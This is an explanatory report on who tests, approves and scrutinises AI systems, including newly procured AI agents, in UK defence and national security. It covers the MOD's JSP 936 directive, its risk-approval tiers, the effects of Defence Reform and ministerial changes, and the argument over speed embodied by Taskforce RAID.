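# Who checks AI in UK defence and national security: the bodies responsible for assurance and oversight

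## What AI agents do in defence, and which bodies have a say

The British armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan operations, guide drones and draft paperwork. No single regulator checks these systems. The Ministry of Defence (MOD), which runs the armed forces and buys their equipment, writes its own rules for AI and approves its own systems. Other bodies, some in government and some attached to Parliament, test models, advise on security, audit the spending or ask questions afterwards. These arrangements developed for software that acts only when a user instructs it, but the MOD has now begun to buy AI agents, which act without needing an instruction for each step.

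In June 2026 the MOD announced that it would pay Defence Holdings, a small London firm, just under £227,000 for three months' work on a prototype called Project Strong. Its full title is "Sovereign Agentic Decision Support Prototype" (Stotles, *Project Strong*). The software is meant to bring intelligence together on one platform, use it to generate courses of action, and support the "rapid, human-controlled deployment of authorised effects" in cyberspace, the information domain and supply chains (Dunlop, 2026, *Britain set to award AI military decision support contract*). "Effects" is the military's word for whatever its operations do to an adversary. Stotles' later listing, *715884538-Project Strong*, confirms that the MOD placed the contract.

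An AI agent, or agentic AI system, receives a goal and carries out a series of steps towards it, using software tools or equipment, with little human direction in between. An analyst who asks a chatbot a question gets a few paragraphs back and decides what to do with them. Given the same question, an agent might search the files, compare what it finds, draw up options and prepare the chosen one for execution. The government described more modest civilian uses in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, with agents that fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments for citizens.

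The Ministry of Defence's *Pj HARMOS* (2025), a plan for military medicine, describes the steps more clearly than Project Strong does. It sets out a pilot by the department's innovation hub, worth an estimated £700,000, for about 50 planners. A planner would enter a location, the number of personnel and what they will be doing there. The software would use reports from past exercises, historical data and open sources to write a draft medical plan, with versions for different roles, and flag the risks. Staff take five days to write a first draft. The hub wanted the software to produce one in about 30 minutes for colleagues to review and correct.

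The Royal Navy has gone further and given its staff an agent to work with. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Agentic AI Solution for ISCM* (2025), between 25 and 50 people are to use it inside the Navy's own digital environment, in a trial from November 2025 to February 2027. The supplier, Frontera Holding Company, received the £111,734 contract without competition. The Navy's notice covers in detail which networks the agent must be compatible with, but does not mention what the agent may do unprompted.

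These small sums are a poor guide to what is at stake. Less than £250,000 bought a prototype with only one human decision between it and a cyber operation. A system that reserved its closest checks for expensive programmes would miss it.

### Why an agent is harder to check than a chatbot

When software only answers questions, the person reading the answer is responsible for checking it. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, from a freedom of information request, that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI output. This is a weak safeguard, but it does mean that nothing happens until somebody has read the text. An agent carries out most of its steps without that pause. If it misreads a report at the start, every later step builds on the mistake, and the person at the end sees a finished plan in which the mistake may be hard to spot.

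The MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which draws on academics, industry and civil society, met in December 2025 to discuss a new version of the department's policy. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members wanted agentic AI on the list of challenges the policy would address. They also worried about AI used well before a targeting decision, where its influence on the decision may be large and "invisible". One suggestion was that future doctrine could look at how operators and organisations keep track of the many small actions that different AI systems have informed, and how they have been checked. Agents pose a similar problem, although the panel was discussing decision-support software generally.

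An agent also acts on other systems, so its errors can go beyond the wrong sentence a chatbot might produce. With access to a network, it can alter a file, send a message or task a sensor, so its permissions matter as much as its accuracy. In November 2026 the Navy agreed a multi-million-pound deal to put Cobalt software into UK Commando Force, the Royal Marines' raiding force. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) describes a product that joins all the force's sensors, autonomous platforms and data feeds into one fighting system. The department does not call Cobalt an agent, but any agent that ran on it would have access to many systems.

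An AI model may also change after it has been approved. A company that hosts a model can update it overnight, and the armed forces want to be able to change models quickly too. When Dstl, the MOD's research laboratory, tested AI-equipped drones for finding landmines, it was pleased that its staff could rapidly retrain the models to recognise new threats, according to *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*. On 2 December 2026 the government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, the maker of Cobalt. The contract will let defence swap AI models from many suppliers in and out without replacing the systems underneath, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). That frees the MOD from dependence on one company, but test results for the old model may be of little use to a commander in judging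 the new one, so somebody has to decide whether the old approval still holds.

### Assurance, oversight and the four jobs

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its critics both call for "assurance" and "oversight", two terms that are easily confused. Assurance means gathering evidence and arranging it into an argument about how far a system can be relied on for a stated use. This definition follows the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which adds that poor assurance can do harm by letting an unsafe system into use too soon or by holding a useful one back too long. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade body techUK, argues that in practice assurance has to mean tests under realistic and hostile conditions. Testers deliberately attack the system, feed it data unlike the data it learned from, and check whether its confidence matches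 its accuracy.

Oversight is scrutiny of the people who build, approve and use a system, by someone who can question them, report on them or stop them. A programme may have excellent assurance but no meaningful oversight if only the people who want the system see the evidence. Oversight can also exist without assurance, for example when a parliamentary committee can summon a minister but has no test results to ask about.

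Between them the two words cover four different jobs.

- **Setting rules.** The MOD does this for itself. Its main text is JSP 936, an internal directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, which binds the department's staff but is not a law.
- **Testing.** Suppliers and project teams do much of it, with help from government laboratories and specialist companies.
- **Approving use.** This falls to the officials and commanders in charge of a programme, who pass the larger risks upwards.
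- **Scrutinising from outside.** Parliament, auditors and independent commissioners do this, mostly after the event.

Each component organisation of defence, such as the Army or the equipment-buying agency, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who sees that governance is in place and reports on it every year. Despite their title, RAISOs do not clear AI systems. The Ministry of Defence says explicitly that they do not act as "developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems".

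The table sets out the standing bodies with a part in any of this.

| Body | What it does | Whom it answers to | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) | Writes MOD policy on AI | The MOD's permanent secretary and ministers | No; others apply its rules |
| Defence AI Centre (DAIC) | Gives technical guidance and develops assurance frameworks | MOD leadership | No |
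| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Carries out research and trials for the MOD | MOD ministers | No; it reports to those who decide |
| Defence Safety Authority | Regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents | The Defence Secretary | Yes, on grounds of safety |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests the most capable AI models | The Cabinet Office | No |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Advises on cyber security | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and through it the Foreign Secretary | No |
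| Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | Oversees the use of surveillance powers | Reports to the Prime Minister | Indirectly; its judges can refuse a warrant |
| Information Commissioner | Enforces data protection law | Parliament | It can halt the use of personal data, with wide exemptions for national security |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Examines the work of the intelligence agencies, largely in private | Parliament | No |
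| Commons Defence Committee | Questions ministers and officials and publishes reports | The House of Commons | No |
| National Audit Office | Audits public spending, the MOD's included | Parliament | No |

Only three of the eleven bodies in the table can halt anything, one on grounds of safety, one for unlawful intrusion and one for misuse of personal data. None of these grounds is specific to AI. An agent that drafts bad plans that look good may pose no danger as the safety regulator defines it, need no warrant and use no personal data. In that case, none of the eleven could switch it off. Ministers and the commanders and officials running the programme could, but they are also waiting for the system to be delivered.

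Where a body sits matters as well as its powers, and the first four in the table are all inside the MOD. Dstl and the Defence Safety Authority are among the 17 component organisations that each nominated a RAISO after JSP 936 came out, so they report every year on their own governance of AI, like the rest of the department.

### Defence Reform and the changes of 2026

During this period, John Healey, then Defence Secretary, reorganised the MOD under Defence Reform, which took effect on 31 March 2025. UK Defence Journal reported that he found the old system "too often obsessed with process". In a statement published by UK Parliament, the government said it wanted quicker decisions, faster delivery and better value for money. The reform divided the department into four areas, each with one leader. The MOD calls these leaders the Quad, and according to Civil Service World's *John Healey unveils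 'biggest shake up of UK defence'*, all four report to ministers.

- The permanent secretary, the MOD's senior civil servant, runs the Department of State, which makes policy. The DAU belongs here.
- The Chief of the Defence Staff, the most senior officer, heads a new Military Strategic Headquarters and for the first time commands the chiefs of the Navy, Army and Air Force.
- The National Armaments Director, a new post, leads the group that buys equipment and oversees Defence Equipment and Support, the main purchasing agency.
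- The Chief of Defence Nuclear runs the nuclear enterprise.

In principle this helps with checking, since different leaders now write the rules, buy the systems and use them, but how much it helps is doubtful. On 10 June 2026, all four leaders and Healey signed an open letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which said that defence must adopt AI faster than its adversaries and asked staff to "be bold". The National Armaments Director, Rupert Pearce, is under particular time pressure. In Forces News' *Change needed, but progress being made to procure kit for Armed Forces*, he spoke of cutting the timings of major programmes by two thirds, which would leave little slack for tests that start late.

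The details have also been slow to settle. The Ministry of Defence's *How Defence Works* (2015), for years the standard guide to the department's structure, now carries a warning that it is out of date and will be replaced "in due course". In December 2025 the head of the DAU told the ethics panel that relationships between the new areas were still being worked out. Nobody had yet confirmed who would chair the panel.

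Healey resigned as Defence Secretary in June 2026 over planned defence spending, and Dan Jarvis replaced him on 11 June, the day after the letter to staff came out. On 20 July Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Burnham made Wes Streeting Defence Secretary, brought Healey back as Chancellor and gave Kanishka Narayan the first Cabinet post for AI (PoliticsHome, *Burnham's Cabinet*, 2026). The MOD had three Defence Secretaries in under six weeks. Parliamentary scrutiny relies largely on questioning ministers, so this turnover weakens it. A committee that wants to know why a former minister signed something has to ask a successor who wasn't responsible for the decision. The Defence Committee has also had new junior ministers appear before it, including Louise Sandher-Jones. Shephard's *New UK armed forces minister frames High North defence as vital* covers her first appearance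 there as armed forces minister.

There is more continuity below the politicians. Sir Richard Knighton was still Chief of the Defence Staff in November 2026, and Pearce was still National Armaments Director that autumn. Among the politicians, Streeting was still Defence Secretary on 2 December. The older names of the expert bodies also stayed in use. MOD papers referred to the DAU in December 2025, and techUK listed the DAIC and Dstl among the country's AI testers in April 2026. One name is due to change under an Act of 2025, which provides for an Information Commission to take over the Information Commissioner's work.

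AISI kept its name but moved to the Cabinet Office when Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's fact sheet of July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*, also lists AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI among the Cabinet Office's new responsibilities. The state's leading tester of AI models now shares a department with the officials whose task is to spread the technology. This may give its findings more weight at the centre of government, or make awkward findings less welcome. Responsibility for cyber security policy went elsewhere. In SC Magazine UK, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated after the split, and what it would mean for AISI and the NCSC, which need to work closely together.

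### Three views, and where they part

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) considers its approval chain sound. In its report on the RAISOs, it said that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity", but admitted that the work was still at a "formative stage". Others, many of them also in the MOD, emphasise speed. They fear that Britain will move more slowly than its enemies, and argue that review must not hold up adoption. Knighton set up the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) with the same emphasis on speed, insisting in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* that it was no "window dressing" and would deliver capability quickly. People outside government who have examined the same facts want external scrutiny and binding limits. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and openness about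 how the forces use AI. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, objects to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards.

The MOD's confidence in its approval chain conflicts with its leaders' impatience only when a check threatens a deadline, and both camps speak of using AI responsibly. The MOD and its critics have more fundamental disagreements. They disagree partly about whether the approval chain works in practice as it does on paper, across the more than 400 AI initiatives that techUK counts in the MOD, and about whether anyone who scrutinises those initiatives is independent of the department. They also disagree about who controls AI that helps to choose targets, now that the government has set aside £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, according to Drone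 Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Other disagreements concern who is able to test an agent before it goes into use, and how the state and its suppliers should divide responsibility when something fails. Many suppliers can be involved. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) counts 26 companies under contract to supply AI decision support to a single Army programme. The public cannot see the systems that the intelligence agencies use, so there is also the question of who can inspect them on its behalf.

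## The Ministry of Defence's case: its own approval chain is enough

The armed forces fly fast jets, store explosives and run nuclear submarines, so the MOD has had to work out who may take which risks. A named person is responsible for each serious risk. Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lawyers advise on whether that use is lawful. The MOD argues that AI needs some additions to this system but does not need its own regulator.

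The additions are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In the foreword, the director general Alison Stevenson wrote that adopting new technology "is not a new challenge for Defence". The cover note tells organisations to adapt their existing governance and avoid duplicating it. A year later, the ministry argued in its report on the RAISOs that its organisations should now manage AI like any other technology, because AI was no longer experimental.

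### Why the MOD sees no need for an AI regulator

The danger of an AI model depends largely on what it is used for. The same language model might draft job adverts in one office and plans of attack in another. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) therefore declines to list acceptable and unacceptable AI systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system does its work, and one team could build an idea well while another builds it badly. A general AI regulator would have to understand aircraft, medicine, supply chains and personnel records, and the MOD already employs people who do.

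The MOD also wants responsibility to stay with people who cannot pass it on. JSP 936 requires the governance chain to name someone responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, including the correctness of the training data. Outside approval could weaken that responsibility. A commander who knows that a regulator has cleared a planning tool has less reason to question its plans, and after a failure the commander and the regulator could blame each other.

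The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), which explains how the department controls its money and risks, describes several existing layers of checking. Each part of defence checks its own controls. Specialist "functions", such as safety and finance, test the most important controls every year. Auditors from the Government Internal Audit Agency, which belongs to the Treasury, have access to the department's premises and records. Ministers answer to Parliament for the result. Even Taskforce RAID, which exists to field AI quickly, is to work within "strict policies and assurance processes", according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

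The UK government accepts in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that general-purpose AI brings "significant challenges in a high-impact Defence context". It argues that people who already handle high-impact risks are best placed to handle these as well.

This is a good argument for AI inside a missile or an aircraft, which engineers and safety regulators already check. It is less convincing for an agent that exists only as software. None of the department's 13 functions is devoted to AI, so functions such as Digital, Security and Safety have to cover it alongside their other work. The internal auditors may look at any part of the MOD's business except military operations. They could audit an agent that orders spare parts for a depot in England, but perhaps not the same agent on a deployment.

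### Five principles and a risk assessment

The Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) rules begin with the five ethical principles in its policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a blog post by the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes how the unit developed them with the MOD. The MOD attached tasks to each principle in JSP 936.

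- *Human-centricity*: the team identifies everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and weighs the good effects against the bad.
- *Responsibility*: people remain accountable for what the system does. The team records where humans exercise control and who answers for each agreed use.
- *Understanding*: everyone who works with the system knows enough about it to do so responsibly.
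- *Bias and harm mitigation*: the team looks for unwanted bias in the data and the model, and plans for any harm that might follow.
- *Reliability*: the system performs within set limits, copes with inputs outside its design and resists attack.

The MOD concedes that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision made by a machine-learning model, so it relies instead on tests of the system's overall performance. This works well for a mine detector that makes thousands of similar judgements. An agent that draws up one large plan is harder to judge this way, because it can perform well on average and still produce a bad plan.

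JSP 936 gives teams some flexibility. Staff have to comply where the text uses "must", but "should" marks a recommendation. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. This flexibility makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a project has met the rules or recorded a reason for not meeting them.

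Every project then needs an ethical risk assessment. The team carries it out at the start, and again whenever a change in scope or output alters the overall risk. They rate the risk as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, based on how much harm the system could do and how likely that harm is.

The method for doing this is in Part 2 of the directive. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an ethics tool developed with the MOD's laboratory Dstl, lists Part 2 as a risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public. Outsiders can therefore read who approves a severe risk without being able to see the criteria for rating it severe.

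### Who approves which risks

The rating determines how far up the department a project has to go.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The component organisation, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |
| Major | A defence-level committee, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
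| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, the deputy to the MOD's top civil servant, or ministers by exception |

The MOD made these levels independent of cost, so a project may have to go to a committee or a minister even if its budget is small enough for someone junior to approve. In principle, this deals with cheap but powerful prototypes such as Project Strong. For risks rated major or above, officials should also record why they chose AI over existing technology and have those reasons agreed at the right level.

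Teams should base the rating on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the controls are in place and working as intended. The MOD chose this over inherent risk, the risk before any controls are applied, so that senior people can concentrate on the dangers that remain. Almost all aircraft and explosives have a high inherent risk, so if ratings were based on it, ministers would soon be approving routine equipment.

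Projects get what the MOD calls special attention if they use AI in "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, or in any novel or contentious way. Teams refer these projects to the MOD's AI policy unit, the DAU, and notify its technical centre, the DAIC.

Referral applies "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership", but it is unclear whether this condition covers every project on the list or only those outside the two special categories. If it covers every project, a team could rate an armed system that uses AI as moderate risk and keep the decision within its own organisation. Otherwise, the DAU sees every such system. The MOD would have good reason to add a sentence clarifying this.

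### Stopping, handing over and reporting

The MOD's requirements continue after approval. Users must monitor how the system performs and whether it is still operating in the conditions it was designed for. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, in case the model has lost an ability. The DAIC has since issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help with this. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook describes assurance as a cycle of repeated review. It also recommends "system cards", documents that record the risks and operating environment of a whole system in one place.

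If the ethical risk becomes unacceptable, development or use must stop until the risk is under control. The Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) examples are severe harm that is already happening and significant harm that is about to happen. A system in service that behaves outside its accepted limits must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The duty is clear, but the MOD does not name who must carry it out. It would probably fall to the commander using the system or to the senior responsible owner, the official in charge of the project, and either may be reluctant to lose the system.

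RAISOs do most of their work before and after the approval. They must ensure that every AI project in their organisation has proper assurance. When ethical concerns conflict with military effectiveness, they must ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks of the compromise. They must also be satisfied that AI from other countries meets British policy.

When a system passes from one organisation to another, for example from developers to the Royal Navy, the RAISO handing it over must check that the new owners have people to answer for the system. The receiving RAISO must then understand and accept the risk. This is one of the better parts of the directive, since responsibility is easily lost when a project changes hands.

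Senior responsible owners must tell the RAISO about projects of "medium or high" risk, but these words do not appear on the five-point scale. If "moderate" does not count as "medium", a large share of projects could go ahead without the RAISO hearing of them. Large or risky projects are also advised, but not required, to have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. The ethics manager can also hold another job, such as quality or safety manager.

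Once a year, the executive board of each component organisation sends the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. Each statement covers a whole organisation. techUK counted 400 or more AI initiatives, an average of over 20 for each of the 17 organisations. A statement can show that an organisation lacks trained staff, but is unlikely to show that one agent has started making bad decisions.

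### What the safety regulator can reach

The Defence Safety Authority is the best evidence for the MOD's case. It can stop a system on safety grounds, and it answers to the Defence Secretary rather than to the commanders and project leaders whose work it checks. The MOD has therefore shown that it can set up an internal regulator with real power. A Defence Safety Committee, which the MOD describes as its senior forum for safety governance, sits above the whole structure.

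Engineers also work to two defence standards. Def Stan 00-056 sets requirements for managing the safety of a whole system, such as a vehicle or an aircraft. Def Stan 00-055 deals with the "programmable elements" inside it, which are mostly software. The only AI that 00-055 addresses is machine learning, in which software learns from data, and this includes agents built on language models. Teams that use other kinds of AI in safety-related software may have to work out extra requirements themselves.

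Both standards are about safety, and 00-056 defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. A model running on a server cannot injure anyone by itself, so it becomes a safety matter only through the larger system it belongs to. If an agent loads lorries and might put incompatible explosives together, the project team must analyse that hazard and pass it to the people responsible for the whole operation's safety. Neither standard need apply if the agent just writes a poor plan.

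The project must still carry out a hazard analysis, which considers whether the software could hurt people, and follow rules on quality and security. But a regulator can ground a jet, whereas the officer in charge of a planning agent has a RAISO, whose job is to make sure that a process exists.

### A worked example: an agent that orders supplies

Suppose the Army wants an AI agent to keep a brigade supplied. The agent would read stock levels and the training programme, forecast shortages, plan deliveries and place the orders itself. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the main purchasing agency, would buy the software for the Army. The MOD lists logistics planning among the uses that JSP 936 covers, so its rules would apply as soon as someone suggested using AI.

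Two years later, the Army decides that the agent could also assign tasks to armed drones. The table shows who decides at each stage, from proposal to use, for both versions.

| Stage | The agent orders supplies | The agent also assigns tasks to armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The senior responsible owner, with legal advice from the start | The same official, with advice on the law of armed conflict and possibly a weapon review |
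| Risk rating | The project team; probably minor or moderate if a person confirms large orders | The project team, which must start again because the scope has changed; probably severe or critical |
| Approval | The Army, perhaps through a routine business process | The Second Permanent Secretary or a minister, after referral to the DAU |
| Safety | The project's own safety staff, who decide whether it could cause harm | Safety staff working to both defence standards, with the Defence Safety Authority able to step in |
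| Handover | The DE&S RAISO checks that the Army is ready; the Army's RAISO accepts the risk | The same two people, with a much heavier risk to accept |
| Daily use | The commander, whose staff monitor performance | The commander, within the rules of engagement |

The agent must be tested between approval and handover. The Ministry of Defence requires separate data for these tests and a separate team to check the developers' work. The team must try the agent in realistic but unusual conditions and show that it behaves safely in situations it wasn't designed for. The MOD also lets the team argue that the agent is no riskier than the people who did the work before, such as staff officers who planned the deliveries.

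This is a fair standard, since staff officers make mistakes too. But different officers tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas ten brigades using the same agent could all run out of the same spare part in the same week. Testers who compared only average error rates would miss this. They would also have to look at how errors spread, and JSP 936 tells teams to consider failures that cascade from one system to another.

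It also tells them to set limits on where a system works, when it works or what it can do. For the ordering agent, these might include a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and a ban on changing its own permissions. Such limits suit agents well because they still hold when the model makes a bad decision.

In the version with drones, the agent would choose which drone goes where, and that may determine most of what happens next, even if a human operator still decides whether to fire. It would therefore be a poor reading of the policy for a project team to argue that the agent has no kinetic effect and needs no special attention. JSP 936 covers the allocation of tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, so the directive would apply to the agent even on that reading. The team's argument would affect only how senior the person approving the agent must be.

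### Where the rules fit agents badly

JSP 936 has no separate section on agents, although much of it applies to them. It describes an autonomous system as one that can act on a high-level goal and choose between courses of action without depending on human control, a description that would fit most agents. But agents don't fit neatly into either of the Ministry of Defence's two main classes of system. Robotic and autonomous systems are physical platforms that usually move, while digital systems process data and pass the results to a person or another system.

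The MOD observes that digital systems are often "open loop", meaning that their output does not feed directly back into whatever supplies their input. The ordering agent is digital, but its orders change the stock levels it will read the next morning, so a small error in the forecast could grow from day to day without anyone intervening. The MOD admits that the line between the two classes is blurred, and a careful team would use precautions from both.

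A more serious problem is that the approver's seniority depends on the residual risk, so the more confident a team is in its controls, the more junior the person who decides whether that confidence is justified. In the example, the Army's project team gave the agent a low rating because a person would confirm large orders. But that person might have 300 orders to confirm in a shift, find that the first 50 are all correct, and start confirming the rest without checking them. The true risk would then be much higher than the rating, but the agent would have been approved by someone entitled to approve only low risks.

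The MOD would reply that monitoring should reveal the problem and trigger a new assessment. That might happen if anybody were measuring how often the person rejects an order. A simple improvement would be to record the inherent risk beside the residual risk, and to refer a project to more senior approvers whenever the difference depends mainly on human attention.

Office software is a separate weakness. The directive does not cover common productivity tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where "the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Some exclusion is necessary, because a risk assessment for every email would be absurd, but the MOD based this one on the material a tool produces. An office assistant with permission to send messages, move files or book transport can do harm without producing risky material.

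It is also hard to find out whether the risk is low. Thomas reported in November 2026 that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents. JSP 936 requires staff to state clearly when they have used AI to make a document or an image, but these labels are of limited use if nobody collects them. The number of users is also set to grow. In their June 2026 letter, the MOD's leaders encouraged all personnel to use AI and hoped to give as many as possible access to "sandbox" environments for experiments.

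### Approvers who may have gone, and a review that was due

JSP 936 came out in November 2024, and within five months Defence Reform had made it out of date. Markson (2025), in *MoD second perm sec departs as department 'streamlines' leadership*, reported that Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, had left in March 2025. Four days later John Healey, then Defence Secretary, confirmed a slimmer structure, with four directors general reporting to the permanent secretary. Markson mentions no successor, but does not report that the MOD abolished the post.

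Later evidence suggests that the post of Second Permanent Secretary has lapsed. The Ministry of Defence's statement of July 2026 describes its boards, committees and senior roles in detail, but does not mention the post or the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee. A Ministry web page still names the Second Permanent Secretary as chair of the ethics panel, although the choice of chair was still unsettled in December 2025.

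Major risks can still go to the Investment Approvals Committee, though it may not be the ideal place for them. The director general for finance normally chairs it, and its members come mainly from force planning, purchasing, technology and science. Neither the head of the DAU nor any RAISO is listed as a member. The committee handles most of its business in writing and meets once a month for the hardest cases. It is well equipped to ask whether an agent is worth the money, but whether it would notice a failing human check depends on what its advisers show it.

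If the post of Second Permanent Secretary has gone, only ministers are left to approve severe and critical risks, although the MOD meant to involve them "by exception". The annual statements would also have no one to receive them. The obvious solution would be for the permanent secretary, Jeremy Pocklington, to take over both duties, and he may have done so, but the published text of JSP 936 still names the old post.

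The MOD could have corrected this in its first review, which was due by November 2026 because it had promised to hold one at least every two years. At the start of December, the November 2024 edition was still the latest published. The MOD may still have met its deadline, since officials may have carried out a review without publishing it or decided to change nothing. Some work was certainly under way, as the ethics panel had discussed a new version of the policy a year earlier. In the June letter, the MOD's leaders promised to develop its "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". The department also announced an AI Expert Advisory Group to build on the ethics panel's work.

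The missing job title matters because the MOD's whole case depends on named people being responsible for specific risks. At present, a project team with a severe risk would have to ask the DAU who is supposed to approve it. The gap is easy to fix, and the MOD may well have fixed it internally.

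## The case for speed: review must not hold up adoption

Many defence leaders worry less about who approves a risk than about how long approval takes. They believe the side that adopts AI faster will win the next war, so they see slow checks as a danger. Since 2025 two prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have acted on that view with new funding, exemptions from normal controls and agreements with allies.

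### The argument from the battlefield

Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, made the fullest case for speed in June 2026, in his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He argued that war is competitive and that the side that spreads and adopts technology faster wins. He wanted defence to update its assumptions about AI at least every six months, because the best models improve so quickly. On that timetable, a model that took a year to review would be out of date by the time it was approved.

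Knighton also expects Britain's adversaries to use AI in illegal and unethical ways. The Strategic Defence Review, the government's ten-year plan of 2025, took a similar view of rivals' ethics, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). This is a good reason to prepare for fast and ruthless opponents, but a weaker one for copying them, since software that an army hasn't tested may fail in battle.

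Supporters of speed rely most on evidence from the war in Ukraine. Knighton said that the Ukrainians moved and hid their air defences in the days before the Russian invasion of 2022. If Russia had had an AI tool for finding targets quickly, he suggested, it might have destroyed those defences and changed the course of the war. He also called the ability to adapt equipment rapidly "key to victory" and admitted that Britain had not yet achieved this. According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain to buy thousands of drones and vows faster rollout*, Al Carns, then a defence minister, told the Commons that uncrewed systems cause most front-line casualties in Ukraine and that "enough is enough when it comes to regulation".

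The case for speed is also ethical, because holding back a useful system can do harm, as the MOD's report on the RAISOs recognised. A soldier who clears mines by hand while a suitable drone waits for approval is at risk because of the delay. A commander without a tool that could pick out civilians near a target may kill people whom the tool would have saved. Choosing not to use AI therefore has victims too, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty system.

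The ethical argument for speed holds only if the tool is better than what the forces use now. Nobody can say how many deaths a delay has caused until somebody has compared the drone with the soldier, or the targeting software with the analysts, under realistic conditions. Anyone who argues for speed on these grounds therefore needs the test results as much as the critics do.

### What the government decided

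The Strategic Defence Review made 62 recommendations, and ministers accepted all of them. The review called for the Army, Navy and RAF each to operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). In June 2026, Knighton told a Lords committee that the MOD had delivered 17 of the 19 recommendations due by the end of May (International Relations and Defence Committee, *SDR implementation*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Lord Robertson, who had led the review, chaired the session.

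The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) followed that summer and covers £298 billion of spending over four years. The table shows the sums most relevant to AI.

| Purpose | Amount over four years |
|---|---|
| Autonomous systems, including drones, uncrewed vessels and autonomous fighter jets | Over £5 billion |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion |
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million |
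| Project FRONTIER, which provides decision-support software across defence, and related work | £100 million |
| AI to help land commanders make faster decisions | £80 million |
| AI to process data from underwater surveillance | £20 million |

The AI-specific investments total £300 million. Drone Wars UK puts spending on military AI at over £5 billion, which would have to include the AI inside larger programmes. The MOD did not set aside any of the four AI-specific sums for testing, although each project may fund some of its own testing. It did promise clear policy frameworks for "Dependable AI", which JSP 936 covers, and for the responsible use of AI.

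The push for speed continued after the change of prime minister. In December 2026, Wes Streeting, Burnham's Defence Secretary, promised to replace a "complacent peacetime model" of buying arms with a faster one, according to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026).

### Taskforce RAID and the controls it can skip

Taskforce RAID is the clearest practical example of the case for speed. Launched in June 2026, it reports directly to Knighton and works on four problems: making sense of intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, planning operations and controlling swarms of drones. The MOD expects results from "sprints" of six to nine months.

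*New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the government exempted the taskforce from "standard financial and procedural controls". Knighton said in his speech that the taskforce can recruit experts outside the standard process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers, but none of these freedoms exempts it from testing.

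JSP 936 probably still applies, since the launch announcement committed the taskforce to the same kind of assurance that applies to all other AI in defence. But neither the announcement nor Knighton's speech names the directive, and the term "procedural controls" could cover many things.

This vagueness matters because the MOD uses some of the same committees to approve spending and ethical risk. Under JSP 936, a project with a major ethical risk goes to a defence-level body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. If the taskforce no longer needs that committee's permission to spend, its projects may never go there. They could then miss ethical approval too, without anybody having decided to waive it. The MOD could prevent this by stating that financial exemptions do not change who approves ethical risks.

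Knighton acknowledged that the new approach was "not without risk". He described it as a different balance between risk and opportunity, in which a larger opportunity justifies larger risks. Commanders routinely make this kind of judgement. Under JSP 936, however, a project's potential benefits do not lower its risk rating. A team could follow both by accepting a high rating and referring the project to a minister, but a team under orders to "do it faster" may be tempted to argue for a lower rating instead.

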